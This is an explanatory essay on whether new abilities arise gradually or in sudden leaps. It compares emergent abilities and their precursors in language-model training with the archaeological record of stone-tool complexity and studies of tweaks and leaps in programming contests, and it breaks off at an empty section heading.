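# Do New Capabilities Arise Through Gradual Stepping Stones or Sudden Leaps?

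## What "gradual" and "sudden" can mean

Some abilities of people and AI models develop through a long series of small improvements, while others seem to appear without precursors. Researchers who study the human past have long disagreed about which pattern is more common. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) describes a conflict between accounts in which culture changes gradually and at an accelerating rate, and accounts in which long periods of stasis end with the sudden gain or loss of many traits together. Stone tools are the usual example. Some abilities of language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text, also seem to appear abruptly, and researchers dispute how many of these jumps are real.

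Whether abilities arise gradually or suddenly matters for safety because an ability that builds up in visible steps gives people time to prepare, which a sudden one may not. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, describes the problem from the perspective of AI laboratories, which want to know what abilities a model will gain before it gains them. Sudden abilities can sometimes give warning too, because a slow, measurable change inside the model sometimes comes first, and a slow improvement gives no warning to people who aren't looking. "Gradual" and "sudden" also cover several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

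### How human abilities accumulate

Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. It happens through social learning, which means learning from others by watching, copying or taking lessons. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, compared the definitions in use and found four core conditions: somebody changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, because each improvement stays in place until somebody adds the next.

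These four conditions are fairly easy to meet. Homing pigeons met them in an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton discuss. An experienced bird flew with a naive one, which then flew with a new partner, and so on for five "generations". The routes ended up shorter than those of birds that had flown without new partners. The further condition, that the result exceed what any individual could invent, comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who had in mind examples such as the skills that let the Inuit live in the Arctic. Neither version of the definition fixes the size of the steps, so a culture could count as cumulative whether it accumulated through thousands of slight refinements or a handful of radical inventions.

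### How a model acquires abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm measures their error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run is the whole process, from the first step to the last.

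The first phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text in general. Its prediction error is called the loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, and one that gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.7. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

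Because the loss is an average, it can fall smoothly while a single ability changes abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this contrast. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 10 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0009, which is too little to notice on a graph.

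After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Microsoft AI (2026) designed this phase of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", meaning that each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount to the score. Progress in AI comes increasingly from work on models after their initial training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international expert report of that name. An ability missing at the end of pretraining may therefore still arrive later.

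Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can test the model as it was at those moments. Runs with identical settings can still differ because of their random starting point, called the seed. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a public family of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, some runs of the smaller models never learned the skill, and those that did learned it at widely different points. Researchers can therefore say when an ability appears in a particular run, but can give only a range for a model design.

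A capability test is a set of tasks with a score. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the attempt to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers haven't managed to elicit it.

### Distance, gain and time

A new thing can be sudden in three ways: distance (how different it is from its predecessor), gain (how much better it performs), and time (how fast it arrives).

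In a hypothetical village, every farmer keeps grain in a wooden granary on legs, and rats eat a third of it. One farmer puts a flat stone on top of each leg, under the floor, so the rats can no longer climb in. Her building barely changes, so the distance is small, but her losses fall from a third to almost nothing, so the gain is large. Her neighbours copy the idea only when their own granaries rot and need rebuilding, so the village takes forty years to change over. The change is gradual when measured by the difference between the buildings or by the village's total stored grain from year to year, but sudden when measured by the first farmer's own grain.

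The same separation appears in real data. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied competitions in which entrants could read and copy each other's code. They measured how similar each entry was to the current leader and how their scores compared. Among the entries that took the lead, the less similar ones tended to bring larger improvements, but the correlation was weak (−0.15, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so how different an entry was would have been a poor guide to how much it improved the score.

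A tweak is a small change to an existing solution, and a leap is a single innovation that differs greatly from what came before it. In the contests, changes to the leading solution clustered at the two ends of the similarity scale, so tweaks and leaps were recognisable groups. The boundary between them is still partly a matter of choice, and Miu and colleagues counted between two and three tweaks for every leap across all entries, depending on where they drew it. Both terms describe how different an innovation is rather than how well it works, so a leap can fail completely, and the farmer's flat stones still count as a tweak.

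A burst is many innovations in a short time after a long period with few. It is a fact about how innovations are spread over time, and most of the innovations in a burst may be small. Kolodny and colleagues give the example of a fishing net. Once somebody has invented it, people soon find uses for related things, such as a weight to sink the net, or a similar net for catching animals on land. The net itself may have been a leap, while the weight is a modest addition that nobody had a reason to make before. (Their own term "lucky leap" refers to the origin of an invention, a coincidence or a far-fetched analogy that does not depend on the tools people already have. That usually goes with great distance from earlier tools, but it is a different criterion.)

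A jump is a sharp rise in a measured score over a short stretch of time, training or scale, where scale means the size of a model or the resources used to train it. This definition covers gain and time but not distance. If a small model fails a test and a large one passes it, that is a jump over scale. Because the two models come from different training runs, the comparison doesn't show whether the large model learned the skill suddenly or gradually. A better prompt can also produce a jump in an afternoon, without any change to the model's parameters.

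Distance is harder to define for a model than for a tool. Each training step only tweaks the parameters, so the argument about language models is mostly about gain and time. But two consecutive checkpoints can still be far apart in how they process a given text. Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly at one checkpoint to concentrating it on exactly the tokens that the task required at the next.

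### Stepping stones and precursors

A stepping stone is an intermediate form that is kept because it is useful in itself and that can lead to a later innovation. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, built this idea into a program that wires logic circuits together at random. The program keeps a new circuit only if it meets some need on a list better or more efficiently than the existing ones, and every circuit it keeps becomes a component for later circuits. Complicated circuits appeared only when the list also included simpler, intermediate needs. They compare this to radar, which depended on amplifiers and wave generators that people had reasons to build before anyone thought of radar.

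A precursor is a measurable sign that forms before a capability and helps to predict it, whether or not it has any use of its own. Howe's experiments with small language models show that having such a use can make a precursor less reliable as a warning. The capability was copying, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence of tokens will continue as it did the first time. Before a model can do this, it develops an attention head that attends to the preceding token, and Howe used this head as the precursor. In one artificial language, the head was useful only where there was something to copy. It never formed in ten runs on text without repetitions, so its appearance was a good sign that copying would follow. Howe then made a second language in which the preceding token was useful in itself for predicting the next one, and the head formed even in all ten runs where Howe had made copying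 impossible to learn.

In the second language, the head was useful in itself, as a stepping stone is. This made it a poor warning sign when taken alone, because intermediate forms that are useful in themselves often appear where nothing further develops from them.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warns of. A false alarm is a warning in a run where the capability never arrives, so counting false alarms requires including such runs, as Howe did on purpose. Hidden progress is a change inside the model that moves it towards an ability but does not yet show in that ability's test score. For example, in OLMo-2, a public model from the Allen Institute for AI, Howe found that after a billion tokens of training the precursor head was already at more than twice the strength that counted as a warning, while the copying score was still slightly below zero.

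### The spacing of observations

Researchers observe change only at separate points in time. Archaeologists have the objects that survived, and AI researchers have the checkpoints that somebody saved. Ten small changes between two observations look like one large change.

The Pythia checkpoints were saved at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Howe measured how much better these models predicted a random sequence on its second appearance than on its first. The advantage, in the units of loss given above, was 0.022 after about 1 billion tokens of training and 9.7 at the next checkpoint, after about 2 billion. The data fit a rise spread over the whole interval as well as they fit a rise in a few dozen steps. Baherwani and colleagues handle the same difficulty by dating an ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint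 without it and the first one with it. Over most of the run, that date can be wrong by up to 500 steps in either direction.

Wide spacing also makes change look slower. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compiled 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts such as projectile points, pots and longhouses, and found that the longer the interval between two measurements, the slower the change appears. From the fitted relationship, a typical dimension changes by about 2 per cent over one year and about 42 per cent over a thousand. If the yearly change continued in one direction, the dimension would multiply more than three billion times in a thousand years, so much of the short-term change must reverse or stop. An archaeologist with two spearheads made a thousand years apart sees a larger difference than one with two made a year apart, but calculates a pace about sixty times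 slower. Since intervals tend to be longer for older material, this explains at least part of the impression that technology has sped up in recent periods.

Fossils raise the same problem. *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 251 fossil sequences in which only 5 per cent showed sustained change in one direction. The rest divided about evenly between stasis and random wandering. One possible reason so few showed directional change is that episodes of it are often too short for the fossil record to resolve. A record without bursts may also show stasis or random wandering rather than gradual improvement.

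Closer observation does not always turn a sudden change into a gradual one. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, point out that the long quiet periods in the record of stone tools contain smaller bursts of their own when archaeologists examine them closely. In the small models that Howe trained and measured at short intervals, a slight rise in the copying score came before the main one, but the main rise was still steep, and the early rise did not help predict when it would come. A set of observations can establish only that a change took no longer than the gap between two of them. That gap also limits how much warning a test score can give. If testers examine a model every thousand steps and an ability takes three hundred to form, they may well see no sign of the ability until it is fully formed.

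## The archaeological record of stone tools

Stone tools form the longest record of any human skill. The oldest known examples, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and specialists in Hawaii were still making stone adzes some two hundred years ago. For most of that time, hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives) made tools by knapping, or striking flakes off a block of stone called the core. Stone hardly decays, and many kinds of blow leave recognisable marks, so archaeologists can often work out how a tool was made.

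Archaeologists sort early stone tools into broad traditions. Oldowan toolmakers, whose sites date from about 2.9 million years ago, struck simple sharp flakes from cobbles. From about 1.8 million years ago, Acheulean toolmakers also made handaxes, or bifaces, which are large cutting tools worked on both faces. In the later Levallois technique, toolmakers first shaped the core so that one further blow would release a flake of a chosen size and form.

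Listed like this, the record looks like a few inventions separated by a million years without change, partly because of the labels. Paige (2022) points out in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* that archaeologists have no systematic rule for where one tradition ends and the next begins, so a single name can cover much variation.

### Counting the steps of toolmaking

In *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (2013), the archaeologist Charles Perreault and colleagues proposed a finer measure, which counts procedural units. These are manufacturing steps that don't overlap with one another and that each make a distinct contribution to the finished tool. Turning the core between blows is one unit, and heating the stone so that it flakes more easily is another. The researchers applied the measure to 13 assemblages (sets of artefacts, each from one site or layer) and found that complexity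 increased through the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age.

Paige drew up a list of 33 units and recorded which of them appeared in published descriptions of each site. Each unit counts once however often the knapper repeats it, so the total measures the variety of actions in a recipe, not the amount of work. Lomekwi had two units, the use of a hard hammer and the use of an anvil. Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years ago, had seven. Knappers there held the core in the hand, turned it, prepared the surface before striking it, and removed some flakes only to keep the core in shape for later ones.

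Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used these counts to find out when toolmaking became too complex for one individual to work out alone. They analyzed 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*. As a baseline, they estimated how complex toolmaking can get without cumulative culture, using the tools of other primates, the work of inexperienced human knappers, and experiments in random flaking.

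Paige's dissertation uses chimpanzee tool use and random flaking as baselines, and counts the units in each. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two units. In the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees fish for termites with a brush-tipped stick, which takes six units to make and maintain. They fray the end with their teeth, split the stick, separate the fibres, clip it to length, strip off the leaves, and later pull the worn brush through a fist to restore it. In Moore and Perston's random-flaking experiments, a competent knapper struck at randomly chosen points without aiming for a finished form. Some of the results still looked like handaxes or prepared cores, and the longest sequence had five units.

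Before 1.8 million years ago, the archaeological sequences had two to four units, well within the baseline range of one to six given in Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, they had four to seven units, so the most complex slightly exceeded the baselines. After 600,000 years ago, they had five to 18. New techniques in this period included the Levallois technique, soft hammers of wood or antler, and pressure flaking, in which the knapper presses small flakes off instead of striking them (Courthouse News, 2024). Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, but added that earlier hominins may have had cumulative culture in foraging or social life that left no trace.

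Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, arrived at a similar date using a different method. They judged how people would have had to pass on each of 103 Palaeolithic cultural traits. They estimate that effective means of open explanation, perhaps combining gestures and speech, existed by 600,000 years ago. They acknowledge that their judgements of what was hard to learn may be biased, because modern archaeologists did not grow up making such things.

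### A faster rate of accumulation

The step counts show a change in how quickly techniques accumulated. They cannot show that any particular tool appeared at once, because the method records each technique only as present or absent. A technique that toolmakers developed over fifty thousand years looks the same in the data as one that somebody discovered in an afternoon.

The date of the change also depends on the criterion, and two criteria applied to the same kind of evidence have given dates more than a million years apart. In the dissertation, which used 56 sequences, Paige looked for the first one to pass the baselines. That was Nyabusosi, which has seven units, one more than the termite brush. Paige concluded that hominins were relying on unusually complex techniques by about 1.8 million years ago. The 2024 paper instead dates the change to 600,000 years ago, when sequences became *significantly*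 more complex than the baselines.

Paige also tested directly for a change of pace by dividing the record into 100,000-year intervals and counting how many units the longest sequence so far had gained in each. The model was a Poisson process with one change of rate, in which gains arrive at random, at an average rate of λ before some date *k* and α after it. Paige estimated all three numbers, and the 90 per cent range for *k* ran from 740,000 to 40,000 years ago.

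To allow for errors, Paige generated thousands of artificial datasets in which each site's age varied within its published limits and each count varied around its original value. This extended the range for *k* back to 2.7 million years ago, with a gap in the middle. The longest sequence gained between 0.13 and 0.57 units per 100,000 years before the change and between 0.40 and 7.72 after it. These ranges overlap, so the acceleration may have been slight. Even at the highest rate, the sequence gained only about one unit every 13,000 years, or roughly five hundred generations, so nobody alive at the time could have noticed the acceleration.

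Uneven preservation is a bigger problem than dating error. Erosion destroys old sites, and only 12 of the 56 sequences are older than 770,000 years. Even if toolmaking had never changed and all 56 sequences came from the same pool, there would be a 79 per cent chance (44/56) that the longest was among the 44 younger ones. When Paige thinned out the younger sites until they were as sparse as the older ones, leaving about three, the plausible dates for a change covered almost the whole record, although the most probable dates were still within the past million years.

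The typical sequence also grew longer, however. The median rose from five units before about 800,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the last ice age, and a larger number of sites does not by itself raise a median. The evidence for a long-term rise in complexity is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sharp acceleration at a known date. Paige's calculation assumes exactly one change of rate, so it would place a break even in a record that sped up smoothly. A real break could also occur without a larger brain or a new climate, since some models of invention produce bursts without any outside cause.

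### Objections to counting steps

Some critics doubt that step counts can show a rise in complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes what an adequate test would require and concludes that no existing dataset qualifies. Researchers have built family trees for projectile points, musical instruments, bicycles and canoes, but these show descent and contain no direct information about complexity. The counts for early stone tools contain that information, but they arrange the tools in a single line rather than a family tree. The longest sequence in Paige's dissertation, with 19 units, comes from a site in Finland about 10,000 years old. If its makers did not inherit their methods from the makers of the other tools in the line, the difference in sequence length is not the result of accumulation.

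Another objection is that counting steps ignores how they fit together. Emory University (2021) describes how Dietrich Stout and colleagues treated toolmaking actions as letters and looked for the "grammar" that combines them. They found that making simple flakes and making later handaxes involve the same letters, but handaxes require a more complex, hierarchical grammar. The choice of measure can also change which methods rank as more complex. Paige cites a study of hierarchical structure in which Levallois methods ranked as more complex than the blade-making methods that followed, although some of the later blade industries have the highest step counts.

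Paige addresses worries about arbitrary counting with a codebook that defines each unit, specifies which evidence is enough to count it as present, and gives examples of evidence that falls just short. The counts and codebook are public in *Dataset describing presence or absence of stone tool making techniques* (2023), so anyone who disagrees with a count can redo it. The simulations described above also show how far plausible errors would change the result. Some errors are hard to remove because a layer can mix the waste of several groups who never met, and their separate techniques may look like one long procedure.

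None of this establishes the missing ancestry, and other chapters of the dissertation suggest that stone tools may be unable to establish it. Paige examined two migrations well documented by other evidence, of Ancestral Puebloan people within Arizona and of Austronesian speakers across the Pacific. In both cases, stone technology reflected the population's history weakly or not at all. The Puebloan migrants' stonework was at least as similar to their new neighbours' as to their own ancestors'. The critics are therefore right that the counts do not trace a lineage. The claim that later recipes exceed what chimpanzees, novices and chance can produce is narrower and does not depend on a lineage.

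### The dispute over modern behaviour

In the best-known argument for sudden change, the archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that people began to behave in a fully modern way only about 50,000 years ago, and that the change was rapid, probably because a genetic mutation had altered the brain. Art, ornaments, bone tools and fine blades seem to appear together in Europe soon after that date, along with *Homo sapiens*. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), pointing out that these things occur in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. In their view, people in Africa developed modern behaviour gradually, and the sudden change in Europe was the arrival of people who already had it.

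Some of Paige's results fit the gradual account. A second dataset in the dissertation records how many of 21 types of tool and core appear in each of 1,195 assemblages. The richest assemblage, with 17 types, is from Twin Rivers in Zambia and is about 200,000 years old. Paige also found that, at sites from before 12,000 years ago, the median step count was 10 for modern humans and 10.5 for Neanderthals and their close relatives. This is weak evidence against a late mutation, because it rests on 17 sequences and the modern human ones come from both before and after Klein's date. Modern humans did have somewhat more tool types, with a median of 8 against 6.5.

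Some evidence also points to a rapid change late in the record. Symbolic objects become much more common after about 45,000 years ago. Younger objects have had less time to decay, but Colagè and d'Errico report that Kelly, Mackie and Kandel tested whether better preservation could explain the increase and concluded that it was real. Both sides may be partly right, since McBrearty and Brooks were concerned with when each behaviour first appeared, and a behaviour can exist long before it becomes common.

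The absence of a behaviour from the archaeological record is weak evidence that people were incapable of it. Stibbard-Hawkes's *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* looks at what present-day African foragers make and use. These people are as modern as anyone, but many of them move camp often and work in materials that rot, so they may leave almost no lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. Wooden tools present the same problem. The earliest wooden spears known to Paige came from waterlogged, airless ground in northern Europe, which leaves open whether hominins in Africa had made similar ones long before.

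*Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues, 2024) measures the length of sharp edge that toolmakers obtained from each gram of stone. It covers more than 5,000 pieces in eight assemblages from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. The assemblages run from the late Middle Palaeolithic, through the start of the Upper Palaeolithic (the period of the supposed revolution), to the Epipalaeolithic that followed. All five shelters had similar access to stone, so differences in raw material should not distort the comparison.

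Edge per gram was the lowest in the whole series at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, even though blades, which are long narrow flakes, became much more common then. A revolution in efficiency at the boundary should have raised it. It rose sharply only in the next phase, when toolmakers began to produce bladelets, which are very small blades, and rose a little more in the Epipalaeolithic.

Simple geometry explains why small blades matter so much. Treat a blade as a bar with a triangular cross-section, of length *L*, width *W* and thickness *T*, made of stone of density *d*. It has two sharp edges, so the total edge is 2*L*, and its mass is *dLWT*/2. The edge per unit of mass is therefore

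2*L* ÷ (*dLWT*/2) = 4/(*dWT*).

Making a blade longer doesn't increase its edge per gram, because edge and weight grow in proportion, but halving both its width and thickness quadruples it. This matches the measurements, in which edge per gram depended strongly on width and thickness and only weakly on length. The first Upper Palaeolithic blades were wide and thick.

Knudson's *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology* (2024) presents the result as evidence of gradual change, but there was still a marked increase in efficiency. It came after the boundary, and at a different time from the new tool shape. Edge per gram is also only one measure of performance. Kadowaki and colleagues note that a large, thick blade can be resharpened many times, so toolmakers who travelled a lot may have had good reason to prefer it.

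### Handaxes in western Europe

Handaxes seem to appear suddenly in western Europe. European sites older than about 700,000 years contain only cores and flakes, except for Barranc de la Boella in Spain, where hominins left a few crude handaxes between 1 million and 900,000 years ago. Well-made handaxes appear about 200,000 years later, at nearly the same time, at two sites in France and at Notarchirico in southern Italy. Archaeologists have found no assemblages that look transitional.

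Hominins returned to Notarchirico repeatedly, so its layers show how toolmaking there compared before and after handaxes arrived. *With Impressions Chosen from Another Time* (Carpentieri, Moncel and colleagues, 2023) covers layers from about 695,000 to 670,000 years ago, with the first handaxes appearing about 680,000 years ago. The rest of the toolkit stayed much the same when they appeared, which suggests that they did not come with a new way of thinking about stone. In layers with and without handaxes, toolmakers used simple, efficient methods to get small flakes from local pebbles, and they coped equally well with the small size of the stone. Carpentieri and colleagues suggest that any change in behaviour may already have taken place by the time of the lowest layers.

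The abrupt arrival of handaxes in Europe is also weak evidence about how they were invented. Toolmakers in Africa had been making them for about a million years by then. Hominins seem to have abandoned much of Europe after about 780,000 years ago and returned during a warm period around 700,000 years ago. If the newcomers brought handaxes, the tools would appear suddenly in the European record however slowly the technique had developed elsewhere. Toolmakers already in Europe, like those at la Boella, could also have developed handaxes locally. It is hard to tell which happened from the tools alone, because stone tools are only weakly linked to known migrations.

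People who left a layer without handaxes may still have known how to make them. The available pebbles may have been unsuitable, or the work at that spot may not have required large cutting tools. The new excavation trench at Notarchirico also exposed only 8 to 26 square metres, so a few handaxes could easily lie just outside it.

### The origins of prepared cores

The Levallois technique is a better candidate for an invention with visible intermediate steps. It became common in the Middle Palaeolithic, but some older Acheulean sites contain cores that resemble it. One is Jaljulia, in central Israel, which hominins visited between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago or somewhat later. Rosenberg-Yefet, Agam and colleagues (2025), in *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, analysed 65,174 pieces of flint from five parts of the site. They describe some cores as "proto-Levallois" because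 the knapper appears to have prepared the surface before removing the intended flake.

These cores occur among large numbers of ordinary flakes and handaxes. By the study's counts, 190 of the pieces, or about three in every thousand, are flakes from prepared cores. If the cores belong to the ancestry of Levallois, the technique was a minor part of an older toolkit for a very long time before it became a major method. The cores would then fit the idea of a stepping stone, provided that their makers found the flakes useful at the time.

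Researchers disagree about whether these cores are ancestral to Levallois. According to Rosenberg-Yefet and colleagues, White and others consider them unrelated. The random-flaking experiments give a reason for caution, since chance blows produced a similar core in five steps. However, knappers at Jaljulia seem to have chosen their stone on purpose. They used fine, even-textured flint more often for prepared cores than for handaxes, and they made similar choices in one of the oldest parts of the site and in one of the youngest. Accident alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, although good flint may simply produce more cores that happen to look prepared. Even if the technique was deliberate, it could have died out at Jaljulia and arisen again elsewhere.

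### Loss and reinvention

If early groups kept forgetting how to make stone tools and rediscovering it, two million years of similar flakes would reflect repeated reinvention, with nothing accumulating from one to the next. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in the dates of 91 Oldowan sites in Africa. They found four noticeable gaps, of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years, and tested whether any was too long to be explained by chance in which sites archaeologists have found.

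The test compares the gap with the spacing of the *k* sites that come next in time, where *k* was 5 or 10. It produces a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is larger when the gap is long relative to that spacing. If a single process generated all the sites, the probability of a value at least as large as *S* is

*p* = (1 − *S*)^(*k* − 1).

With *k* = 5, a gap passes the usual threshold for surprise, *p* < 0.05, only if *S* is above about 0.53. None of the four gaps passed it under any version of the test, and the lowest *p* was 0.07. Key and colleagues take this result, together with earlier work on the oldest tools and the Acheulean, as evidence that toolmaking continued in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

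The test could only have detected a very long and widespread loss. A region might have gone without stone tools for 10,000 years, some four hundred generations, without leaving a gap that anyone could recognise today. Key and colleagues state that the dates can't show whether people handed down toolmaking or repeatedly lost and reinvented it, though they consider social learning the more likely explanation.

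The archaeologist Claudio Tennie has argued that the earliest techniques were easy enough to reinvent. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) tested this with 28 volunteers. Each spent up to four hours alone with a box that held a reward and was tied shut with a rope. They had a river cobble, a block of granite and a half-sphere of glass that would break like flint, but no instructions about making tools. According to a questionnaire afterwards, 25 of them had never seen anyone knap stone. All 25 used early knapping techniques, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without help. Two volunteers had never heard of stone tools, and each made a first cutting tool in under 25 minutes.

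These volunteers were modern humans who had used knives all their lives, and they knew from the start that something in the room should open the box. *Stone Toolmaking May Not Have Required Cultural Transmission* (Bolakhe, 2022) reports that chimpanzees in similar experiments by Tennie's group did not make sharp tools. Early hominins presumably fell somewhere between the two. Discovering how to make a flake is also easier than becoming good at it. Paige cites experiments in which people made sharp flakes more efficiently when taught. He also cites a comparison of early Ethiopian sites whose differences may reflect local habits that toolmakers copied from each other.

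John Shea, an anthropologist who did not take part in the experiment, told Bolakhe that it showed such tools can be explained without culture, but not that culture was absent. Continuous production of simple flakes is therefore weak evidence of accumulation, because any group that lost the skill might soon have rediscovered it. Quick rediscovery is much less likely for a blade industry with 15 or more distinct steps, many of them useless without the others.

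## Experiments and contests in which people innovate

Archaeologists rarely find failed attempts, and they can seldom tell who copied whom. The programming contests that Miu and colleagues studied left a record of both. The software company MathWorks ran them between 1998 and 2012, and each set one problem and lasted about a week. Once an entry had run successfully, everyone could see its score, code and author's username and build on it. The study covers 19 contests, with 47,967 entries in total and an average of 120 participants each. (From 2004, MathWorks hid the entries for the first two days, and the analysis leaves those days out.)

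*Understanding Human Culture* (Miu, 2017) describes programming contests whose problems no program could solve exactly in the time available. In one contest, entrants received a list of words with different values and had to fill a crossword grid with the words worth the most in total. Entrants in these contests relied on methods that gave good answers rather than perfect ones, so there was usually room for improvement. On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Progress was uneven, with periods of little change between large jumps in the score, and only about 6 per cent of entries beat the current leader.

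### Separating tweaks from leaps

Miu and colleagues compared each entry with the current leader line by line. Their similarity index is

*C* = 2 × (number of lines in common) ÷ (lines in one entry + lines in the other),

which is 1 for identical programs and 0 for programs that share nothing. Suppose the leader has 200 lines. Somebody who rewrites 10 of them and keeps the other 190 gets 2 × 190 ÷ 400 = 0.95. Somebody who keeps only 10 lines in a program of the same length gets 0.05. Half of all entries scored above 0.9, and most of the rest were near the bottom of the scale.

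The index measures differences in the text of programs, which are an imperfect guide to differences in method. An entrant who renamed a variable throughout would change many lines without changing what the program did. The index also compares each entry only with the current leader. In the Colour Bridge contest, entrants moved to a new type of solution and later returned to an older one. An entry that revived the old idea would have looked very different from the leader, although everyone had seen the idea before.

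The timing of submissions can mislead in a similar way. Miu reports that some entrants held back their most promising solutions until the end so that nobody could copy them. If one of them had privately improved a program through thirty small changes, the public record would show a single leap.

### How much each contributed

Entrants submitted two to three tweaks for every leap, but the entries that took the lead included 16 tweaks for every leap. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely to succeed. Successful leaps, however, brought larger improvements. The table gives the average gains, which Miu and colleagues rescaled to make the contests comparable.

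| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Entries submitted, per leap submitted | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Entries that took the lead, per successful leap | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain of an entry that took the lead | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
| Standard deviation of that gain | 0.0022 | 0.0171 |
| Total gain (number × average) | 0.0048 | 0.0033 |

A successful leap gained about eleven times as much as a successful tweak, but successful tweaks were sixteen times as common. Tweaks therefore produced about three-fifths of the progress and leaps two-fifths. Either could look like the main source of progress, depending on whether one counted the successes or looked at the largest ones.

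There were only two or three times as many tweaks as leaps, so by the same figures, an attempted leap added on average between 1.4 and 2.1 times as much to the leading score as an attempted tweak, counting failures of both kinds. Entrants wouldn't necessarily have done better by leaping more often, because a new program presumably takes much longer to write than a small edit, and time was short.

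The standard deviations are several times larger than the averages, so a few very large gains account for much of each total. If tweaks and leaps together made up all 2,399 leading entries in the similarity analysis, only about 140 were leaps, and the standard error of their average gain is 0.0171 ÷ √140, or about 0.0014. For contests of this kind in general, the true average gain from a leap could plausibly be between 0.0005 and 0.006, so leaps might contribute anywhere from a tenth as much as tweaks to slightly more. Even this range is rough, because the gains are unevenly distributed.

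The standard deviation also implies that at least one tweak improved the score by about 0.016 or more, roughly five times the average gain from a successful leap. An entry that takes the lead cannot have a negative gain, and when no gains are negative, the largest must be at least the average plus the squared standard deviation divided by the average. For tweaks, this is 0.0003 + 0.0022² ÷ 0.0003, or about 0.016.

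### Leaps made from old parts

If there were two or three tweaks per leap, leaps made up between a quarter and a third of all entries. But at least half the lines were new to the contest in only 3.8 per cent of entries. Most leaps must therefore have consisted mainly of existing code, some of it from the entrant's own earlier attempts.

Miu and colleagues also traced each line of code to the most recent earlier entry that contained it. Successful leaps drew on an average of three such entries, and successful tweaks on two. But when they traced lines back to their first appearance in the contest, leaps had 36 original sources and tweaks had 64. A tweak copies most of its code from the leader, which had already accumulated code from many earlier entries, whereas a leap more often combines code from different entries. The difference between three sources and two is small, but it fits the researchers'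 suggestion that many leaps put old code to a new use. A program can therefore be a leap from the leader and still be a recombination of code that was already public.

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) compared participants in the same contests and found that the most successful group submitted programs ranging from near-copies of the leading program to entirely different ones. Participants who always submitted programs unlike the leading one hardly ever took the lead, and those who always stayed close to it rarely did. The number of entries may explain part of this pattern, since participants who took the lead submitted on average ten times as many entries as those who never did. Submitting more entries gives a participant more chances both to lead and to try something unusual.

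Wooten's *Leaps in Innovation* examined what follows a large improvement, using 25,898 attempts in contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. Its "leaps" are jumps in the score, however similar the new model is to the old one. After such jumps, entrants submitted more often if the contest was still at an early stage, and scores continued to improve. This suggests that a breakthrough can encourage rivals.

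The organisers of the MathWorks contests fixed both the problem and the scoring, so an entry could perform a given function better but could not introduce a new one, as the fishing net did when it created a use for weights. The variety of code in circulation fell as each contest went on, because entrants kept copying the leader. Miu and colleagues suggest that the diversity of human culture may come mainly from innovations that make new functions possible. The 16-to-1 ratio does not measure how often those innovations arrive by leaps.

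### Cumulative culture in the laboratory

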